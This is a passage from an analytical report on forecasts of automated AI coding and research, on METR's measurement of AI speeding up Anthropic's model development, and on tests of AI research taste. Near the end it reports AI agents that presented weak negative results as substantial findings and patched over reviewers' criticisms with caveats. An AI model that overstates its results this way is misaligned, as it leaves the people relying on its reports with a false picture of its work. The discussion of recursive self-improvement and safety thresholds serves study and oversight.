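New evidence played a small part in the shift. The group links only 0.6 years of it directly to a new measurement, which showed that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the group's old median settings predicted. It left out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% success, which suggested faster growth. The forecasters said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

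The forecast date moved from 2027 to 2031 mostly because the forecasters added obstacles that had been there all along, not because AI progress had disappointed. Their old model didn't account for a shortage of chips for experiments and made too little allowance for discoveries getting harder. A growth model that leaves out such obstacles usually predicts progress that is too fast. If four changes to the structure and inputs could move the date by five years, an obstacle still missing from the new model could plausibly move it by one or two.

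The five-year shift also depends on which of the old model's forecasts is used for comparison. Assuming steady exponential growth in horizons, the old model gave September 2028, which makes the shift three and a quarter years. The new model still gave a 9% chance that an SC would arrive before the old model's median.

Kokotajlo moved his forecast later mainly because of the model. His intuition was that an AC could not be more than five years away and that events would follow *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two, but he decided this was probably wrong. He also thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow down within a year or two.

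### The revision of April 2026

Three months later they had not slowed down. In April, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave four main reasons:

- It switched to METR's January 2026 set of tasks.
- It added results for three new models: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Both forecasters shortened their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time. The old median was 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now used 4 months and Lifland 4.5.
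- Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he required for an AC from three years to one.

The third reason probably had the largest effect. Ten doublings take 15 fewer months if each takes 4 months instead of 5.5. The lower requirement shortens Kokotajlo's forecast by about six more months. If doubling times stayed constant, these two changes would more than account for his revision.

This time the forecasts changed mainly because of evidence, but the evidence was less clear-cut than the list suggests. The trend was faster partly because METR changed its tasks, and Kokotajlo lowered his requirement based on judgement.

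The group also cited evidence from outside the benchmarks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies, whom the group respects, still expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group gave their views only a little weight because many other researchers expected it later.

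### Coding uplift as an anchor

In August 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate what an AC requires, coding uplift and revenue. A required horizon was hard to choose, and forecasters disagreed strongly about whether doublings speed up. Each forecaster decides how much weight to give the horizon, coding uplift and revenue, which the group calls anchors.

Uplift receives the most weight. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to the speed of coding, so the forecasters track the part above 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. Their simple version needs only three inputs:

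time to AC = *D* × log₂((*U*_AC − 1) / (*U*_now − 1))

- *D* is the time in which uplift minus 1 doubles.
- *U*_now is coding uplift today.
- *U*_AC is the coding uplift at which AI would qualify as an AC.

The AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's median values as 5 months, 2x and 20x. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings:

5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

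Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| An AC corresponds to 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
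| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |

The 4x figure is the geometric mean from an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026. The 1.2x and 1.04x figures are the ends of a range that METR found in a study and considered too low. If today's uplift is 1.2x instead of 2x, the date moves by only a year, even though AI's contribution would be a fifth as large. A large error in present uplift therefore changes the forecast little, provided that the doubling time is right.

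The doubling time is harder to defend. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

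If employees exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time is unaffected. But the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second was a geometric mean. Part of the apparent growth could come from the change in who answered and how the answers were averaged, and two such surveys are weak evidence for an exponential trend.

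In the full model, forecasters enter today's uplift and its growth rate, not the 20x threshold. These inputs determine the shape of the automation curve, and the model calculates when AI could do all of the coding. As AI approaches that point, the doublings become shorter, and faster research shortens them further. According to a reader's comment to the AI Futures Project, the median from this anchor in Kokotajlo's forecast is October 2027, about seven months earlier than the simple formula gives.

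A serious objection from the same reader discussion was that uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, while an AC must work without people. By Amdahl's law, coding could become 20 times as fast while people still did a twentieth of the original work. If AI could not do that twentieth, the company would have no AC despite the speedup. One of the forecasters replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work and that uplift is a fair proxy for how much remains. That proxy is reasonable while the remaining tasks resemble the ones AI has already learned, but it is least reliable at the end, when the hardest tasks are left.

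Uplift still has an important advantage over time horizons because it concerns the developer's actual projects. Naam's complaint that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work therefore does not apply to it.

### Revenue as an anchor

The revenue anchor relates the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points:

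revenue growth factor = 10^(increase in ECI / 15)

The group estimated in August that the ECI was rising by 15 points a year, which implies that revenue grows tenfold a year. Anthropic's revenue had grown at that rate for several years. The forecasters expected growth to slow and used a median of fivefold to sevenfold a year. If an AC would bring in 100 times today's revenue, it would be two years away at tenfold growth, 2.4 years at sevenfold and 2.9 years at fivefold.

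The figure of 100 is invented for this example, but the forecasters also had to guess the real threshold, because no company has had an AC and nobody knows how much revenue one would bring in. In December 2025 the group had avoided this problem by extrapolating revenue until it matched the size of the world economy. Starting from about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

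Revenue is easy to measure but can change for reasons unrelated to capability, such as the two the AI Futures Project mentions: profit margins and the share of chips that a company uses to serve customers. Readers added that competition could hold revenue down even as models improve, and that trial projects and generous financing could raise it without any improvement in the models. The project was right to trust this anchor least. Revenue is most useful for checking whether customers find the models as valuable as benchmark scores suggest.

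### How far the three anchors agree

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date for AC. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident in his forecast. The agreement is some evidence for the date, since revenue, survey answers and benchmark results could have implied very different years.

The three dates are not independent. The same person chose the inputs for all of them, and the same simulation of compute, staff and research converts each requirement into a date, so an error in the simulation would shift all three together. The group admits that its members may have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

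In August, the group corrected an error in the shared simulation. The simulation had treated the current pace of AI progress as the pace human researchers would reach alone. That pace already includes AI's help, so counting the help again made the forecast too early.

### What the forecasters add to the model

Lifland and colleagues published these all-things-considered forecasts for AC on 16 August 2026:

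| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All of these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group adopted this condition explicitly in August. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some members were already assuming there would be none. A small part of any change since April could therefore come from the clearer definition.

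The three forecasters nearly agree on how soon an AC could arrive. They differ much more on how late it could arrive, and Kokotajlo is by far the most confident on that question.

In December 2025, Lifland put his AC median at mid-2032, later than the new model's late 2030. As in April 2025, he added time mainly because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes. He now thinks his own later date for the SC looks more accurate than the old model's. He added less time than he did for *AI 2027* because the group has tested the new model more thoroughly.

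His other reason is that the model assumes training data improves in step with algorithms. If developers run short of human-written text and good practice tasks, and AI-generated data turns out to be a poor replacement, progress will be slower than the model predicts.

Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought his model results were too confident. They gave about a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for unknown problems, and because he suspected that AI's judgement and its willingness to do what people intend might improve more slowly than its technical skill. Uplift would then grow more slowly, because people would have to keep checking the work.

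Halstead also saw reasons for an earlier date. He expected developers to spend more on data centres than the model had projected in December. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If AI is closer to human research taste than he had thought, it is probably closer to human coding ability too.

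Of the three, only Kokotajlo moved his median earlier than the model's. He subtracted one month because events seemed to be following *AI 2027* at about 75% of its speed, a pace that would bring an AC in mid-2027.

Lifland attributes some of his remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo to their different inputs to the model. Kokotajlo also argues that an AC need not handle tasks of every length, as long as its horizon grows faster than the length of the tasks it has to do. Lifland says he does not fully understand this argument. Outside the model, he wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog, the biggest difference is probably "pure vibes". Given recent progress in coding agents, 2027 or 2028 feels right to Kokotajlo but too early to Lifland. In November, METR's findings at Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecasts again.

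## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI development

Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts in November because METR had estimated how much AI already speeds up AI development. Every forecast with feedback depends on this quantity. Suppose a milestone would take 48 months to reach without AI. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.2, it would take 40 months. With a factor of 2, it would take 24 months, or less if better models then speed up the work further.

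### From faster coding to faster progress

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development in 2026 range from barely above 1x to 12x, largely because they measure different things. Coding uplift is how much faster a person writes software with AI. Labor uplift is how much more a research team gets done with AI. Acceleration is how much faster AI models improve when AI helps develop them, and the strength of the feedback loop depends on it.

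*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines "4x serial labor acceleration" as the point at which Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but having every technical employee work four times as fast. That includes thinking, writing and holding meetings, so an AI that only writes code can't match it unless coding is most of the job.

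Before AI, a hypothetical researcher spent 30 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and analysis and 10 hours on meetings, reading and decisions. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the same work takes 30/12 + 10 = 12.5 hours, so the researcher gets 3.2 times as much done. The table converts this gain into progress using Cotra's simple model, in which discovery rises with the square root of labor and better methods account for half of overall progress.

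| | AI speeds up three-quarters of the work 12 times | AI speeds up all of the work 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| Labor uplift | 3.2 | 12 |
| Pace of discovery (square root of labor) | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Overall progress | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Even if AI made researchers 12 times as fast at everything they do, progress would be only about 2.2 times as fast. Staff who report 12x and an evaluator who estimates 2x may therefore both be right. This does little to confirm the 12x, though, because the square root is an assumption. If chips limited research less than Cotra assumes, a much smaller speedup of researchers' work would double the pace of progress.

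### What staff report

In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic staff reported a 4x uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. In October, they reported 12x for the company's best internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Taken literally, these answers imply that uplift tripled in about six months.

The figure came partly from informal polls on Slack, which METR considered very weak evidence. Infobae reported that employees put little effort into their answers and that a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which assessed the dangers from its models, drew on an earlier survey of how staff used them. METR (2026) concluded in May that this survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its sample size and the coarseness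 and framing of its questions. Anthropic had published only a summary of the results, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

The choice of average also matters. In one system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic gave a median uplift of 2x among heavy users and a mean of over 3x. Participants in a LessWrong discussion on wunan's page suspected that both were inflated. One high answer can easily produce a gap like this between the median and the mean. If five people answer 1.5, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8, the median is 2 and the geometric mean is about 2.6, but the 8 raises the mean to 3.2.

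Answers also depend on the question. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR asked. The gap makes sense because AI lets people do a lot of work they would not otherwise have bothered with. A researcher who makes 20 charts in the time two used to take is ten times as fast, but the extra 18 may add little.

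The same respondents answered an identically worded question for each date. They estimated a value gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. They estimated the 2025 figure from memory, but their answers still show a much slower rise than Anthropic's polls.

Anthropic said it took the 4x figure for Mythos Preview seriously and that it was consistent with its own experience of the model. Redwood Research thought a true fourfold labor speed-up very unlikely. Kwa's estimate of more than 2x, from the volume of merged code, is compatible with either view. The surveys are good evidence that staff find each new model more useful than the last, but poor evidence for any particular speed-up factor.

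### The Automation Index and the training-code test

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the work itself rather than asking people how productive they feel. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the AI R&D work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" refers to level AL4, where Claude does most of a task under human oversight. Business Today reported that AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work. No area had reached AL5, or full autonomy. About 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

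The index does not translate directly into a speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times. The true speed-up could be larger, because AI also assists with most of the other work, or smaller, because people must check what Claude has done. The index's steep rise since February may also overstate the growth in Claude's contribution, because a type of work can stay just below AL4 for months and then reach it with a slightly better model.

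Anthropic also tests models on a research engineering task. It gives a model a program that trains a small language model and measures how many times faster the model can make it run. The score is objective, but it is easy to mistake for a measure of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose Claude made the test program 50 times as fast. Anthropic's real training code would have far less room for improvement, because experts have already spent years on it. If Claude doubled the speed of that code, Anthropic would gain a one-time compute multiplier of two, not a lasting doubling of the pace of research.

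### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best evidence on acceleration itself comes from an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. Anthropic also gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on agents, and staff surveys by team. It withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

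METR's main published measurement is a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, it would now be rising by 19. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

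The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR changed the method, the benchmarks or the set of models, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though Rodriguez reports that almost every version came out at around two. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the doubling was the judgement of most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment.

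Three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, are important to its result. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Anthropic's own estimates had already risen before METR published, from at least 1.5x in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to 1.7x in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku estimate because it includes the newer models. Outsiders cannot test those models, so they cannot check the most informative points on the chart.

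The result surprised people who had studied the question closely. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

### Reasons for a lower estimate

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4x. This may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. Its earlier pace would then be a misleadingly slow baseline, which would weaken the case for a doubling. Or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, so that Anthropic's scores reflect its progress better than theirs do, which would leave the case largely intact. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected to cast doubt on METR's finding but was convinced after checking part of it with public data, according to Rodriguez.

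The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4x, by a different argument. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. In the invented example of an index that rises 19 points in a year, suppose five points came from such a jump. The underlying pace would then be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate. One year of data is too little to distinguish well between a jump and a faster pace. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, but not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

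Another possible problem, which METR acknowledges, is that growth during its baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. This seems doubtful for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested which of several curves best predicted data not used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. These models first appeared during METR's baseline period, so the baseline already includes some of that faster growth. Baseline growth could still have been slow for Anthropic alone if its rivals gained more from reasoning models at first.

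AECI may also overstate the improvement because it covers only well-specified tasks, but it can miss improvements too. METR observed that scores in mathematics had not accelerated much, even though AI systems were solving famous open problems. When models already do well on a benchmark, their scores have little room to rise to reflect such progress.

Anthropic's progress on measurable tasks seems to have accelerated, by a factor that could easily be 1.4 and could also exceed 2. The published scores alone do not justify much confidence that the pace exactly doubled.

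### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic used much more training compute in 2026 than in 2025, but this alone does not explain faster progress. Compute was already growing before October 2025, and steady growth in compute should produce roughly steady growth in capability. Compute would have had to grow faster than before to explain an acceleration. METR had data on training compute in many parts of the development process and was confident that no such change had caused the acceleration. This does not fully answer Ord, because compute can grow steadily over several years and still reach the models in uneven steps.

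After ruling out compute, METR considered what else had changed. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but not why it lasted so long. Anthropic's use of AI, by contrast, kept growing. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but calls this substantially uncertain.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues also calculated. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast in total, the same share would give about 1.3 times, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. The estimate of AI's contribution therefore depends at least as much on the total speedup as on AI's share of it.

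In an interview, one researcher told METR that Anthropic had found very promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This use of AI helps with the search for ideas as well as the coding. It can help even if the AI lacks good judgement, because people who can easily try many ideas have less need to choose the right one in advance. Staff said that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

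The timing also fits, because progress sped up in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But METR thinks other causes also played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, so the timing is only weak evidence. The case that AI sped up progress depends more on what sustained the faster pace through 2026, which is also the question that the redactions make hardest to assess.

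METR then asked whether anything would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It looked at algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck. It could not rule out a much faster pace within six months. METR has little confidence in this assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if nothing prevents progress, a shortage of chips can still keep a tenfold gain in labor from producing a tenfold gain in progress, as in Cotra's model.

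METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted much of it, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers go faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Someone who read the full report might therefore reach a different conclusion. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

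### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had said in its August Risk Report about its threshold of two years of progress in one. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

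In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Both judgements are reasonable. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so no available measurement could show that a company was just below the threshold. A developer that wants an early warning should therefore act when its estimate comes near the threshold.

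Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, replied the day METR published, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it and so increase the risks that worried METR. He also promised that Anthropic would publish a report within weeks, analyzing its pace and where it stood against its safety policy.

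Anthropic addressed the threshold sooner, though briefly, in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. It first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then filed an amendment on 10 November saying it had determined that the threshold was met. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the amendment, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

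Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. The filing is more useful for measuring acceleration. Acceleration comes from everything Anthropic does with AI, including its work with unreleased models, so an assessment of one public model can easily miss it.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify either measure, and that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt as safety work.

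The waiting period could at least improve the measurements. If Anthropic published how much capabilities research its staff completed in the 14 days before they got a new model and in the weeks after, outsiders could see how much the new model sped up research compared with the previous one. This comparison would depend much less on staff guessing how productive they would be without AI.

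## From automated coding to automated research

Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it 30 times as fast, the speed-up that the AI Futures Project requires of a superhuman coder (SC). By Amdahl's law, the researcher becomes only about 1.9 times as productive:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/30) ≈ 1.9

Coding now takes up just 3% of the working time, so the next big gain has to come from speeding up the rest of the job. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's forecasts implied that AI would take over the rest about a year after coding. His median date for an automated coder (AC) was November 2027, and Lifland and colleagues report that he saw a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029.

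### What coding leaves over

Once coding is nearly free, a company can run as many experiments as its chips allow. To go faster, it needs either more chips or more insight from each experiment:

research output = experiments completed × value per experiment

Research taste determines how much a researcher gets from each experiment. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both estimated that a top researcher gets about four times as much as a median one. An AI whose taste improved from median to top would therefore help as much as quadrupling the computing power for experiments.

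In the AI Futures Model, the time from AC to SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves afterward. A shortage of chips limits the speed-up from coding. The gap is short if AI can already choose experiments about as well as an ordinary researcher when the AC arrives, and long if its taste has barely begun to improve.

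### Models of the gap

*AI 2027* came with a supplement on takeoff, the period after the superhuman coder (SC) arrives. As in its coder forecast, the team estimated how long people would need for each step without AI, then shortened those estimates to account for a growing speed-up from AI.

Suppose a step would take people 48 months, but AI speeds it up by a factor that grows exponentially from 5 to 20 as the work proceeds (these factors are invented for illustration). The step would then take about five months. If the speed-up stayed at 5, it would take almost ten.

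The human-only times are guesses, and the first has a large influence on some of the others. The AI Futures Project says it worked backwards from its estimate for the step from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to find how quickly research gets harder, then used the result to estimate some of the later steps. If the first estimate was too low, those later estimates were probably too low as well.

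Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) examines whether software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips after AI had taken over all the research. Progress would accelerate if *r* were above 1, where *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, but the same chips can also run twice as many AI researchers, so every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is higher, the number of researchers grows faster than the amount of research needed, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, assuming that twice as many researchers do twice as much research.

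| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings if the first takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 11 months |
| 1 | 1 | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months |

Davidson and Houlden estimate *r* mainly from how much less computing power AI has needed over the years to reach the same performance. *GATE*'s exponents for human research labor, 0.4 and 0.32, correspond to an *r* of 1.25, slightly above the threshold.

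The AI Futures Project prefers to look at research taste because it expects taste to drive most of any such acceleration. Its model calculates the ratio between successive doubling times from how much better top researchers are than median ones, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

In the December 2025 model's median case with Lifland's inputs, each doubling of AI's contribution took 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. The *AI 2027* model had assumed each would take about 30% less time than the last. But progress accelerated on taste alone in 38% of the new model's simulations, and 17% were at least as fast as the old model. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which the group based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills.

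Progress can be fast even when taste alone does not accelerate it, because the company keeps buying chips. In December, Lifland's model gave a 43% chance of going from AC to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60%, partly because AI might also speed up chip design and production, and a company with abundant AI labor could turn to research that needs less computing power. In August 2026, the group slowed its projected takeoff somewhat by adding the time needed to train a new model with each set of improved methods.

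In the model, early dates also tend to come with short gaps. Among simulations that reached an SC in 2027, 35% had a ratio below that of *AI 2027*, twice the share in all simulations. Part of this link comes from the forecasters' assumption that fast progress in coding goes with fast progress in taste. Kokotajlo was not sure the link was right, because he thought that if automation came late, companies would have so many chips by then that the takeoff could be extremely fast.

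### Measuring research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published by P-Zero Research in October 2026, measured AI's taste directly. It compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight problems from AI development, with at least two experts per problem. To separate taste from coding, it had the models and experts only design experiments and interpret the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all the code. Each model and expert had 40 hours on one H100 chip.

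They keep the real problems secret but published a similar one. The researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) from about five billion tokens of raw web text, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts text well in nine languages. The raw text includes spam and cookie notices, and it has 100 times as many tokens of German as of Zulu. A good researcher has to decide what to filter out, how to balance the languages, and which ideas to test first.

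The main score compares how much chip time a model and the best human expert need to reach the same result. A model scores 2 if it needs 20 chip hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. GPT-4 scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the score doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that.

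The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, without accelerating. The compute score can still rise fast, because results usually improve slowly towards the end of a project. If an expert's score rises from 95 to 100 between hours 20 and 40, a model that reaches 100 at hour 20 has halved the chip time, although its result at that point is only five points better than the expert's. A fast-rising compute score therefore shows that AI wastes fewer experiments, but it is weaker evidence that AI can find something the expert would have missed.

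Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' final submissions against the published literature. Most adjusted known recipes or combined known methods, some changed a known method, and none introduced a new one. None of the experts' submissions introduced a new method either, which weakens the result as evidence that AI can't invent one. A problem that one chip can solve in 40 hours may not require a new method.

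The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, two models' scores fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. In real research nobody supplies the scoring method, so the level of 2.3 is probably too high for work at a leading developer. However, an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and a developer could afford to spend far more on each attempt.

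To show what their result might mean for forecasts, Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August settings. The chance that progress would accelerate on taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at designing experiments, but they measured only the latter. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), their result was one reason Jack Clark of Anthropic now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

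### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of research that TasteVal leaves out. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for chips and full web access to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

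The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions close to those the original authors had taken. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both papers received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The logs show where the agents went wrong. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They asked other AI systems to review their work, and those systems pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both also finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

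The comparison is not entirely fair. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. But the agents did not spend all their money, so a bigger budget probably would not have helped, and Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures on one of the questions when they repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding agent.

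The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best human experts. So it could design experiments almost as efficiently as an expert when it had a number to improve, but it failed when it had to decide what would count as an answer. This is good evidence that TasteVal leaves out an important skill. It does not show how long that skill will take to develop, because newer models have not had the same test.

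### How strong the feedback is

Economists can estimate whether AI's help is enough to keep progress accelerating without listing the skills AI still lacks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what would happen if a company's staff and chips stopped growing. Progress in AI methods would accelerate by itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

- *a* is the percentage by which the rate of discovery changes when existing methods are 1% better. It is below 1 in most fields, because ideas get harder to find.
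- *b* is the percentage by which AI capability rises when methods are 1% better.
- *c* is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when AI is 1% more capable.

If *a* were 0.6, for example, AI's contribution *b* × *c* would have to exceed 0.4. AI could meet this condition while doing only part of the research. Even complete automation might not be enough, because ideas could get harder to find faster than AI improves.

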